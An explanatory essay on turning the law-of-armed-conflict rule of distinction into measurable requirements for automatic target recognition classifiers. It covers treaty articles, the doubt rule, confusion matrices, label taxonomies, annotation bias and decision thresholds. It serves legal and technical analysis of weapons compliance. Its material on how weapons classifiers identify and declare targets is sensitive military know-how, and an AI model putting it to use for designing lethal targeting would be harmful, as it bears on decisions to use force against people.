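# Turning the Law of Distinction into Measurable Requirements for Target Classifiers

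## What the law asks and what a target classifier does

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the body of treaties and custom that limits how armed forces may fight. Its central rule for attackers is distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. In automatic target recognition (ATR), a machine processes sensor data to locate and classify objects of military interest. ATR has been used for decades with little conflict with this law. For example, the Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, shoots down missiles approaching a warship, so it has few civilians to distinguish from its targets. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places. The treaties do not specify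 the labels, thresholds and tolerable error rates that engineers need to build such systems.

### The rules

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Its basic rule, in Article 48, is that the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.

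Under Article 51, attackers may not target civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so a civilian can lose protection and regain it. The Protocol defines civilians as everyone outside certain listed categories, chiefly members of the armed forces. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not aimed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be aimed at one. Under the rule known as proportionality, it forbids attacks on lawful targets where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

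Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. A military objective makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. Everything else is a civilian object. A tank meets the test by its nature. A school will usually meet it only through its use, for example as a mortar position, and may stop meeting it once the mortar crew has left for good.

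The doubt rule, in Articles 50(1) and 52(3), requires attackers in case of doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. National manuals differ on how much doubt triggers the rule.

Article 57 sets out what attackers must do to comply with the prohibitions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that nothing in the Protocol forbids attacking it. They must choose weapons and tactics with a view to sparing civilians, and must refrain from attacks that would cause excessive harm. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

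By 2023, 177 states had ratified the Protocol, but the United States had not, and a treaty binds only its parties. When states generally follow a practice because they regard it as law, however, it becomes customary law, which also binds states that never signed a treaty. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who were professors at the US Naval War College and had no interest in overstating what binds the United States, accept in *Out of the Loop* that most of the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities are customary law. Sari describes the duty to verify as customary law too. The U.S. Department of Defense also describes verification as an obligation, and added a section on it to its Law of War Manual in 2023. Customary law also applies to conflicts inside a single state. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its casebook that parties to these conflicts may target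 fighters, but may target civilians only while those civilians are directly participating in hostilities.

The doubt rule is less firmly established in customary law. Until 2023 the American manual denied that custom contained any presumption of civilian status. The revised text tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who criticise the change in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), call the rule's customary status unsettled. They have a point about the evidence, because states rarely publish how they pick targets, and when a party to the Protocol gives someone the benefit of the doubt, an outsider can hardly tell whether it is following the treaty or custom. The disagreement matters less to a system designer, because the treaty and the current American manual both favour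 presuming protection when the evidence is mixed.

### A duty to try

The drafting history shows that verification is an obligation of conduct, meaning that the attacker owes a certain effort but does not guarantee the outcome. Sari recounts that the ICRC's 1973 draft offered two versions. In one, planners "shall ensure" that the objectives are duly identified as military; in the other, they take all reasonable steps to ensure it. The United Kingdom objected that the first version implied an unrealistic absolute duty, and Belgium argued that precautions were a matter of means, not results. The conference settled on feasibility, which states have since read as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. Those circumstances include the danger to a patrol that goes out for a closer look and a shortage of reconnaissance aircraft that other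 units also need.

An attacker who strikes a bus after every practicable check indicated a troop carrier has not necessarily breached Article 57, while one who strikes a real troop carrier without checking may well have. Error rates are therefore an imperfect measure of compliance, because they measure results, while the article requires care. A low error rate can be evidence that an attacker took that care.

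The duty also applies to the particular object the attacker is about to hit. In Sari's example, an attacker can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class without knowing whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal took the same approach in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander at the siege of Sarajevo. It refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they fell and required a case-by-case distinction.

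Sari breaks verification into four steps. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides what the object is in law, and confirms that the target is the object the information described. The duty to verify continues up to the moment of attack, so a single decision early in the planning is not enough. A machine can plainly help with gathering information and confirming the target, but it is much less obvious whether it can perform legal characterisation at all.

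### One image through an ATR system

An infrared frame from a helicopter's camera reaches the ATR system as a grid of numbers, along with data such as position, altitude and range. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of an ATR textbook, describes the system's basic design as two components in sequence.

The detector, or prescreener, searches the whole frame for anything that stands out and passes on a list of candidates ranked by strength. The list must be short enough for the next component's limited computing capacity, but long enough to include the targets, because the rest of the system cannot recover a target that the detector leaves out. In one illustration in the chapter, one detector has to pass on 8 candidates to include 95% of the targets, and another has to pass on 64.

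The classifier takes a small rectangle of the image around each candidate. It rejects clutter, meaning objects that resemble targets but are not, and can assign a category from a fixed tree of labels, such as vehicle, then tank, then T-72. In the process, the system computes a score for how target-like the candidate is. If the score clears a threshold that somebody has set, the system makes a declaration, which is a report of a target at that location, with its label and usually an estimate of probability. A candidate that scores 0.83 is declared a target if the threshold is 0.80, but not if it is 0.85.

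Testers measure how often the declarations are right by running the system on images that have reference labels, called ground truth, and comparing its outputs with those labels. Each candidate falls into one of four cells, and the grid of counts is called the confusion matrix. The invented counts below describe a test on 1,000 image rectangles, 100 of which show a target.

| | Declared a target | Not declared a target |
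|---|---|---|
| Target (100) | 90 correct detections | 10 misses |
| Not a target (900) | 45 false alarms | 855 correct rejections |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system declares, here 90/100, or 0.90. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it declares, here 45/900, or 0.05. Neither rate is very useful without the other, since a system that declared a target at every pixel would have a perfect detection rate. The predictive value is the share of declared targets that are real, here 90/(90 + 45), or about 0.67. One declaration in three is wrong, even though the false alarm rate is only 5%, because non-targets outnumber targets nine to one.

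Raising the threshold might leave 70 detections and 9 false alarms, for rates of 0.70 and 0.01. Lowering it might give 98 detections and 180 false alarms, for rates of 0.98 and 0.20. Each threshold, with its resulting rates, is an operating point. A plot of the detection rate against the false alarm rate over all thresholds is the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, which radar engineers developed in the 1950s. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. Getting a higher detection rate at the same false alarm rate takes a better system or an easier set of images.

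A ROC curve describes performance only on the test set that produced it, and according to the chapter, there is no assurance that a given threshold will deliver a pre-specified performance on new data. Describing the classifier as having a single adjustable threshold also simplifies somewhat, since a system meant for an extremely low false alarm rate would need different algorithms, not just a stricter threshold.

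The denominator of the false alarm rate is the number of non-targets. Testers can count these in a fixed set of rectangles, but nobody can say how many there are in a real landscape, so engineers instead count false alarms per square kilometre, per hour or per frame. Those figures are often called false alarm rates too, but they are not comparable with the 0.05 above.

Misses and false alarms matter differently under the principle of distinction. A miss leaves a lawful target undetected, which is a military disadvantage. A false alarm may label a family car or a patch of warm ground as a target, and the confusion matrix counts both in the same cell.

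### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The effect of a declaration depends on the system that contains the classifier. In an autonomous weapon, a declaration can lead directly to the use of force. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines such a weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator. It is usually assumed that the operator has set a target profile beforehand and the machine finds the objects that match it.

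A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets for people but does not itself apply force, so at least one human decision comes between its output and any use of force. Sari gives the example of Project Maven, an American programme that uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in video and satellite imagery for analysts. Another example is Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-checks telephone, imagery and location data before it generates an alert.

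The difference has legal consequences because the rules on weapons apply to an autonomous weapon, including the legal review of new weapons under Article 36. The technical difference is less sharp. *Definitions and Performance Measures* says that most ATR systems can be regarded as *aided* target recognition, in which the machine reduces a human operator's workload. The same classifier could in principle serve in either role.

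The question of measurable requirements arises for autonomous weapons because nobody looks at the particular object after activation. Sari argues that the operator therefore cannot complete the duty of verification at launch, because the duty concerns the actual object and nobody yet knows which object that will be. On Sari's reading, the ICRC wants the operator to complete the duty before launch. Under either view, the person who activates the weapon relies on the classifier to tell a launcher from a lorry and needs to know how often it fails.

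The same problems arise in decision-support systems, where a person makes the decision, because the classifier's threshold determines which objects appear on the list that person sees. The person cannot consider a vehicle that the threshold has excluded. Sari notes that in some uses the operator's role may be reduced to confirming the machine's output. Even an analyst with plenty of time has to assess the reliability of the information, and can hardly do so without knowing how often the classifier's declarations are wrong.

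### How the question arose

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that said fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet legal standards and called for a ban. The Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 the same month. Schmitt and Thurnher replied the following year. They argued that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, while others would be unlawful only if forces misused them, and that a ban was premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage.

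Much of this was a disagreement about performance. One side predicted that a machine could never meet the standard, and the other that it could in suitable conditions. Both predictions are hard to test while the standard has no measurable form.

Governments took up the subject in a UN Group of Governmental Experts under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where much of the effort has gone into definitions. In 2019 the Group wrote of the "identification, selection or engagement of a target", which suggested that autonomy in one function might be enough. The chair's draft of 5 June 2026 instead covers systems that can perform all three functions, those that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. In Washington, too, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). A definition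 determines which machines a rule covers, but not how reliably they must tell one object from another.

### Four translations

Turning the articles of the Protocol into a specification that an engineer can build and test against takes four translations. People disagree about whether these translations make sense at all, because a legal judgment about one object at a particular time may not be something that can have an error rate.

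Legal status has to be turned into a label that a target classifier can use. Under Article 52, a military objective is whatever meets the article's test at that moment. The textbook chapter defines a target much more broadly, as "any object of military interest". It also lists the enemy T-72 and the T-72 in NATO service, which are the same tank, among its ambiguous cases.

The doubt rule prescribes what to do in an uncertain case but sets no numerical threshold for uncertainty. Somebody has to choose that threshold before a classifier can issue any declarations.

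If verification is an obligation of conduct, some honest mistakes do not breach the duty to verify, and an engineer will want to know how many. An error budget would state the number or rate of mistakes allowed for a whole task and divide it among the parts of the system, but Article 57 does not specify the total.

A classifier that performs well over open desert may do badly over a town. The duty to take all feasible precautions therefore has to be translated, in part, into limits on where, when and against which types of target a commander may switch the system on.

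## From legal status to class labels

A classifier learns each label from examples and can assign only the labels its developers chose. Learning from examples works well for "T-72", because T-72 tanks resemble one another. "Civilian" is much harder, because the law defines the word by exclusion. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) defines civilians, for targeting purposes, as people who belong neither to the armed forces nor to an organised armed group. A shepherd, a dentist and a four-year-old share no feature that makes them civilians, only the fact that they don't belong to a fighting force, which a camera cannot record.

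Developers cannot collect examples of every civilian, so they usually train on targets and treat everything else as "not a target". This matches the structure of the law quite well, but it works only if developers can describe the targets. A person or object can become a lawful target through membership, conduct, present use or intended future use, none of which need be visible. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), a paper on machine learning for defence against drones, warns that writing distinction into a system's development requirements can even hinder compliance with it, because compliance depends on the context of use.

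Where a sensor cannot measure a legal property, developers can use a proxy feature that it can measure. Soldiers also rely on proxies. A uniform is a good proxy for membership of an army, although a uniformed soldier who is unconscious is not a lawful target. Whether a proxy is adequate depends on how closely it matches the legal property, which varies greatly between kinds of target.

### Objects that are military by nature

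Objects that are military by nature are the easiest to label. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists enemy weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships as examples. Their contribution to military action changes little from day to day, and they seldom resemble civilian objects. For example, a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of one type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship.

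A sensor can measure an object's shape, heat, sound and radio emissions, but not who owns it or whether destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, which is the second half of the Article 52 test. A tank abandoned in a ditch a year ago may have the same outline as one in service, though destroying it may no longer bring any advantage.

Sari compares two Israeli weapons that recognise military equipment in different ways. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target. It searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a stored library of signatures from hostile air-defence systems, and dives onto the emitter when it finds a match. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the weapon aborts the attack. People have decided in advance that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. Since the emission is the feature that defines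 the category, a match applies their decision directly.

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with automatic target recognition (ATR). Its software compares the camera image with representations of target types learned from data. In standard use, the pilot picks the target type and assigns a particular target to each weapon. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that an operator sends to look for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown at launch. This version would classify every candidate by learned proxy features, so its reliability would depend on how well those features match the legal category. The network may rely on features that are not part of the target. For example, if most of the training pictures showed artillery in ploughed fields, it may have learned to identify artillery partly by the fields.

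The two differ in degree, since the radar emission that the Harpy detects is also a proxy. A radar that one country has sold to another emits the same signal whichever of them operates it. But a transmitting radar is contributing to the enemy's air defence at that moment, so the signal is closely tied to the reason the radar is a lawful target. The main mismatch occurs when a radar stops transmitting. It remains military by nature, but the Harpy aborts, so the attacker misses a lawful target. A learned visual feature may have no such tie to the object's function, and relying on it can lead to attacks on civilian vehicles that share the feature.

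Sari adds that if a system adjusted its own target profiles as it learned, it would no longer be clear whether the system was applying a legal characterisation that people had made or making a new one. Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may make such characterisations.

### Objects that are military by use, location or purpose

A civilian truck becomes a military objective when an army uses it to carry soldiers to the front, but only for as long as that use lasts. A camera can record the truck's outline, the heat of its engine, its direction and perhaps the number of people in the back. A classifier has to infer whether those people are soldiers and what the truck is currently being used for. The ICRC warns that an autonomous weapon designed to strike utility trucks repurposed by enemy soldiers would carry a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

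Purpose, which in Article 52 means intended future use, is even harder to label because the evidence for it lies in the enemy's plans. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a house that fighters once used to store weapons. It may still be a weapons store, it may become one again, or a family may have moved back in. They also describe a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross, but it is unclear whether destroying it would meaningfully affect the enemy's operations. An attacker with a perfect photograph of the bridge and correct information about the crossing might still not know how to label it.

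Many objects serve soldiers and civilians at once, such as a power station that supplies both a barracks and a hospital. The American Law of War Manual allows no third category for these dual-use objects, so in law each one either is a military objective or isn't. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models behave in simulated military decisions, quotes this rule but still counts actions against dual-use objects separately, as an indicator of legal risk. This is sensible, because a developer who forces every dual-use object into one of two classes at the labelling stage loses information that a lawyer would need later.

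Proxies for use can agree with one another and still be wrong. In February 1991 American aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed hundreds of civilians sheltering there. The United States had taken the building for a military command centre, citing intercepted communications and imagery of military vehicles and personnel. The site also had barbed wire and chain-link fencing. Signs at the entrance identified it as a public shelter, but aerial surveillance had not picked them up. Adding features to a classifier can help in such cases, and it makes the classifier harder to fool by altering just one feature. But heavy traffic around a building may mean ambulances at a hospital or couriers at a headquarters, and an enemy who knows which features the classifier uses can imitate them.

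### Fighters without uniform

Whether an attacker may lawfully target a person depends on more than whether that person is a civilian. Attackers may target a civilian while that person takes a direct part in hostilities, even though the person is still a civilian, and they may not target a wounded soldier. A classifier with only the labels "combatant" and "civilian" could therefore label both people correctly and still lead an attacker to the wrong decision about each. The attacker needs a label closer to "someone I may attack now".

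When members of an armed group wear no uniform, a sensor can record a person's rifle, route, companions or phone location, but it cannot directly record membership, which is a relationship between a person and an organisation. Schmitt and Schauss describe someone carrying a weapon towards an insurgent basecamp, who may be a member returning to it or a local who is armed because the area is lawless.

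Even complete information would not settle every label, because lawyers disagree about which members count. Schmitt and Schauss, along with many other commentators and some states, hold that attackers may target any member of an organised armed group. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation limits this to members with a "continuous combat function", that is, a lasting role that involves fighting. It treats the others as civilians for targeting purposes. The two views produce different labels for the same people:

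| Person | If any member is a target | If only members with a continuous combat function are |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter who regularly goes on raids | Target | Target |
| The group's cook, at the stove | Target | Civilian |
| The cook, as lookout during an ambush | Target | Civilian, but a target for the time being |
| Villager outside the group, as lookout during an ambush | Civilian, but a target for the time being | Civilian, but a target for the time being |
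| The group's medic, treating patients | Not a target | Not a target |

The effect on test results can be large. Suppose a test set shows 100 members of a group. None are medics or clergy, none are taking part in an operation at the time, and 60 have a continuous combat function. A system declares 90 of the 100 to be targets, including 55 of the 60. On the first view, its detection rate is 0.90 and it has raised no false alarms. On the second, its detection rate is 55/60, or about 0.92, but it has also declared 35 of the 40 civilians to be targets. Two allies who hold different views could run the same test and reach opposite conclusions about whether the system is fit for use, so a specification has to state which definition its labels follow.

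### Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities

*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) describes the three conditions that the ICRC's guidance sets for direct participation in hostilities, all of which must hold. First, the act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. Second, it must cause that harm directly, either in one causal step or as an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation. Third, it must be specifically designed to support one party to the conflict or to harm another.

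The first of the three concerns likely consequences, the second causation and the third purpose, and none is a visual feature. Planting and detonating a roadside bomb is direct participation, while assembling or smuggling its components is not. Two people could carry the same parts along the same road in identical bags, one to a workshop and the other to the place where the bomb will go off. A sensor could measure the bags, the route and perhaps traces of explosive, but not how the errand fits into an operation.

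The same problem arises with more ordinary behaviour. In an example from Schmitt and Schauss, someone digging a hole beside a road may or may not be burying a bomb. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Footage of the theft would look the same whatever the motive, but the theft is direct participation if the thief wants to help the enemy, whereas a thief who acts for personal gain keeps full protection from attack.

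A label of this kind also applies only while the participation lasts, and lawyers disagree about when that period begins and ends. If every frame of a video is labelled "participant", some of those labels are almost certainly wrong. Sometimes people dispute the label even when they agree on the facts. Saito and colleagues consider a civilian hacker who configures a team of autonomous AI agents, gives it a broad goal and leaves it to choose its own attacks. They argue that the current test would by default class this as indirect participation, alongside weapons research, although the rule's purpose is to cover civilians who personally take part in the fighting.

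### People who are surrendering or wounded

Attackers may not target anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, through surrender, wounds or sickness. A camera records much of the relevant evidence, such as raised hands, a dropped rifle or a body on the ground. But the meaning of these signs varies, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, states including Belgium, Cameroon and France read a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States, read it as a wish to negotiate. A developer who labels every white flag "surrendering" adopts the first interpretation.

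Movements can be ambiguous too. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle to raise both hands may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Wounded people may lie still, gesture incoherently because of pain, or crawl towards the enemy's lines to get medical care. A person can go from lawful target to protected within seconds, so a correct label may become wrong between target selection and the strike.

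The dangerous error is a false alarm for the class "tank" but a miss for "surrendering", because someone who has surrendered could then be killed. A recogniser with a detection rate of 0.95 for surrender would miss 5 of every 100 people who surrendered, and averaging that rate into an overall accuracy score would hide those misses.

The ICRC concludes that it is hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. It adds that a force using weapons that cannot recognise a clear surrender could, depending on how it uses them, be denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. In August 2026 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. These limits would keep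 the classes that sensors can identify best and exclude those that depend on conduct and intention.

### Specially protected people and objects

Medical units ought to be easier, because the law gives them an emblem designed to be recognized at a distance. A classifier can learn to detect a red cross, red crescent or red crystal. But a hospital's protection does not depend on displaying the emblem, and an emblem painted for the human eye may be faint in a thermal image. If the system labeled buildings as unprotected because they showed no emblem, it would mislabel every clinic that had lost its flag or never had one.

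The label can also fail in the other direction. Hospitals lose their special protection if someone uses them to commit acts harmful to the enemy, though generally only after a warning from the attacker has gone unheeded. A sensor may detect the emblem and even a mortar firing from the courtyard, but it cannot measure whether the staff received a warning. Some medics carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and a classifier that uses a rifle as its proxy for a fighter will label those with rifles as fighters.

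### Choices inside an ATR taxonomy

ATR engineers were making choices of this sort long before anyone proposed to encode the Protocol. They organize labels in a tree, or taxonomy. *Definitions and Performance Measures* explains that the categories at each level are mutually exclusive and each node has a single parent. The T-72 breaks this structure because both enemy and NATO forces use it, so it belongs under both "friend" and "foe". Engineers can keep "T-72" as one type and determine allegiance from other evidence, or they can split it into two labels that can't be told apart from an image of the tank alone.

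A second example is the civilian version of a military truck. If the system declares one a target, testers can score that as a correct detection, because the truck has the shape the system was built to find, or as a false alarm, because it belongs to a civilian. The chapter leaves the choice to each project. Under the law of distinction, only scoring it as a false alarm makes sense, at least while the truck is in civilian use.

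A third option is a "don't care" class, whose members do not affect the score. This is reasonable for a calibration board that engineers placed in the scene. But if testers put civilian trucks in the class, the system could declare every one of them a target without changing its false alarm rate. Anyone reading a test report with the Protocol in mind should check early what was included in "don't care".

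A programme called Dismount Identification Friend or Foe ("dismount" is military jargon for a person on foot) counted a person as identified if the system determined that he or she was carrying a large weapon and not a confuser, such as a length of timber or a farm tool. This is a good engineering choice, because a sensor can measure the differences between a rifle and a rake. But the label "carrying a large weapon" doesn't separate friend from foe, because friendly soldiers carry large weapons too, and so does a villager with a rifle for self-defence. A buyer who knew only the programme's name could easily assume that the system made that distinction.

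The organisation that funds a programme is generally responsible for specifying the taxonomy but, according to the chapter, may not understand the issue well. Some funders supply test data with targets that do not fit the taxonomy they specified, then complain that the system failed to report obvious targets. It would help to have a legal adviser join discussions of the taxonomy before anyone labels an image.

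### Ground truth is partly opinion

Once the classes are defined, analysts usually assign them to the test images. Engineers call these labels image truth. Ground truth, in the strict sense, is recorded during data collection, for instance by a satellite positioning device on each vehicle, and analysts draw on it where they have it. *Definitions and Performance Measures* says that image truth is more realistically "expert opinion". It reserves the term "error matrix" for cases in which the truth is known absolutely, as with synthetic images, and uses "confusion matrix" for field tests.

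Analysts can mislabel objects when exhaust warms the ground beside a vehicle, dust hides part of it, or a surface blends into a background of the same temperature. Errors are especially likely for objects that weren't placed for the test, such as vehicles at a nearby base that happened to be in the picture. Labelling during the data collection works better than labelling months later.

These errors concern what the object is, but labels can also be wrong about legal status. On a test range, a T-72 is an enemy tank because the test plan designates it as one, and the positioning device confirms only its location. Footage from a real conflict has no such plan, and the label "fighter" may rest on an intelligence report, an analyst's impression, or the fact that somebody attacked the person.

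A perfect score therefore means perfect agreement with the labels. If analysts have wrongly marked 20 of 100 farmers as fighters, a system that makes the same 20 mistakes gets a perfect score, while one that correctly identifies all 100 as farmers is scored as having missed 20 fighters. Random errors are easier to detect. If 5% of the labels in a two-class test are wrong at random, a flawless system will score about 95%, and a second analyst who labels the same images will probably find many of the errors. But that analyst will find none of the systematic errors if they share the first analyst's assumptions.

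### Construct validity

In psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to measure. An intelligence test that mostly rewards a large vocabulary may give very consistent scores and still have poor construct validity. For a target classifier, construct validity depends on how well the labels reflect the law. Accuracy measures only how often the classifier's outputs match those labels, so high accuracy is no evidence of construct validity.

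Militaries rarely publish the label errors in their imagery, but recent research on text offers a close parallel. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the written rules, or codebooks, that people and language models follow when they label documents. (F1 is a common accuracy score that combines detection rate and predictive value.) The paper presents six short reports of security forces in Pakistan destroying hideouts or houses, mostly those of militants or suspected militants. None mentions a casualty or a two-sided fight. The reference labels class three as government attacks on civilians and the other three as attacks on non-state combatants. The language model put all six in the combatant class, so three of its labels were wrong by the reference labels.

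No difference in the victims' status clearly justifies the split, but the weapons differ. All three reports in the combatant class mention helicopter gunships. The three in the civilian class don't, and instead describe police or other security forces demolishing buildings. A program that searched for the word "gunships" would match all six labels. Six reports are too few to show that the annotators chose labels by weapon, but they show how a system could get a perfect score by learning something other than the status of the people under attack.

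Careful definitions help, but they add their own conventions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reproduces a codebook definition of attacks on non-state combatants, with clarifications and examples. The definition covers violence that state forces initiate against armed groups, including American and NATO attacks with manned aircraft or artillery, but puts drone attacks in a separate category. Two strikes on the same militants therefore get different labels if one used a manned aircraft and the other a drone. This may be convenient for a historian of the conflict, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the victims were lawful targets.

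Reviewers can use pairs like these to check military labels. They can look for near-identical cases with different labels and ask the annotators what evidence separated them. They can also collect cases that look alike but differ in law, such as the troop lorry and the refugee lorry, and see whether the labels differ. If the labels differ, reviewers next need to establish whether the deciding evidence was in the sensor data. If it came from an intelligence file that the classifier will never receive, no amount of training will enable the classifier to make the distinction from the image.

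### Bias that starts with the labels

Systematic label errors tend to fall on particular groups. The University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), an article on a thesis by the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, gives an example in which an AI system is more likely to identify a middle-aged man walking down a road as a target than a woman on the same road. The article offers this as an illustration and gives no measured rate. Most fighters are men, so sex and age are statistically informative, and annotators who are unsure will rely on them. The classifier then learns this bias, and a test set labeled by the same annotators will not show it as an error.

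The law is fairly clear that being a male of military age is not, on its own, a sufficient basis for attack. Sari notes that the American manual takes this position. A developer can respond by comparing false alarm rates for men and women who are known to be civilians. This is difficult because the comparison needs civilian labels from a source that did not use sex as evidence.

Later human checks have the same limit. Andersin (2025), who writes about facial recognition and AI decision support in Gaza, urges commanders to take enough time to verify the targets that algorithms generate. Verification will catch a biased label if the commander has independent evidence about the person, but a commander with only the annotator's footage and assumptions will probably confirm the label.

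Labels also go out of date. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) mentions new uniforms and changed legal definitions as reasons a trained model's classifications can become inaccurate. New uniforms require new images, but a new definition is worse because it makes the labels on existing images wrong, even though the images themselves are still usable.

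One way to contain the problem is to limit the classifier's labels to what the sensor can support, such as "T-72" or "person carrying a long weapon". A separate document then states which of those labels the force will treat as lawful targets, where, until when and on whose authority. If an allied battalion with its own T-72s moves into the area, the "T-72" labels are still correct, but somebody has to change the document before the next launch.

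## Setting a decision threshold from the rule on doubt

Schmitt and Schauss recount that the conference that drafted the doubt rule adopted neither of two proposals to specify how much doubt prevents an attack. Australia proposed presuming a person to be a civilian until someone had established otherwise. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed ending the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

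### How much doubt prevents an attack

States and courts have since filled the gap in different ways. The law professor Adil Haque compares the Dutch, Spanish, French and British positions in *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Just Security), which predates the 2023 American revision. Nasu and Watts describe Norway's position in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023).

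| State or court | Standard |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Any uncertainty protects the person, pending proof to the contrary |
| Spain | Any doubt prevents an attack |
| United Kingdom and France | Only substantial doubt counts, and the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation |
| Norway | The attacker weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking |
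| United States | The attacker needs an honest and genuine belief that the target is lawful, and speculation is not enough |
| Yugoslavia tribunal, *Galić* (2003) | Attack is forbidden when it is not reasonable to believe that the target is a combatant |
| Israeli Supreme Court, targeted killings judgment (2006) | The army needs well-founded, thoroughly verified information and carries a heavy burden of proof |

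The ICRC's position is harder to classify. Its 1987 commentary on Article 57 treats "slight doubt" as a reason to call for more information, not as a ban on attacking. Its 2009 guidance on direct participation ties the standard to the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve, given the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision could do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people.

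The American position has changed most recently, and Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, finds it incomplete. In Articles of War's *What's In a Presumption?* Corn compares it to telling a jury that the defendant is presumed innocent but not what would prove guilt. The manual rejects any fixed standard of proof and calls for good faith, which normally describes a state of mind. Corn asks whether commanders break the law if they honestly believe a target is lawful but no reasonable commander would. The manual also makes reasonableness depend on the circumstances, so its drafters may have meant "good faith" as a synonym for "reasonable", the word Corn would have preferred.

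US rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty. The 2013 US policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty". Schmitt and Schauss regard near certainty as a policy choice, and they do not think the positive identification requirement shows that the law itself requires a particular level of certainty.

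A developer of vehicle classifiers also has to check whether the doubt rule applies. According to Nasu and Watts, the presumption for objects covers only those ordinarily dedicated to civilian purposes, which excludes means of transport, and it applies only to doubts about an object's present use. Schmitt and Schauss think doubt can prevent attacks on other objects too. Either way, a bus usually contains people, whom Article 50 protects separately, so a developer would be unwise to rely on vehicles being exempt from the presumption for objects.

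"More likely than not" means a probability above 0.5, but the other phrases have no agreed numerical value. "Any doubt", read literally, would require a probability of 1, which no learned classifier could justify. "Substantial doubt" might begin at 10% or at 40%. An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.90 is therefore making a choice that the manuals leave open.

### A threshold from two losses

Decision theory offers a way to make that choice explicit. Suppose a target is lawful with probability p. Attacking is then a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs L1, the loss from attacking a civilian. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, and it costs L2, the loss from sparing a lawful target. Attacking has the lower expected loss when

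(1 − p) × L1 < p × L2

and solving for p gives

p > L1 / (L1 + L2).

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If attacking a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a lawful target, the threshold is 0.9, and at ninety-nine times it is 0.99. Only the ratio matters, so whoever sets the threshold must decide how many lawful targets they would let go to avoid attacking one civilian, but doesn't have to put an absolute value on a life. Choosing a threshold also implies a ratio. An engineer who chooses 0.8 is treating an attack on a civilian as four times as bad as sparing a lawful target, even if they never thought about the ratio.

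L2, the loss from sparing a lawful target, depends on the attacker's alternatives. It is small if the attacker can strike the same tank tomorrow. With L1, the loss from a mistaken strike, at 9, cutting L2 from 1 to 0.25 raises the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.97. L2 can also account for the British exception for protecting troops, because it is larger when a spared target may kill someone. An uncrewed weapon has no crew of its own to protect, so that part of its L2 includes only danger to other people.

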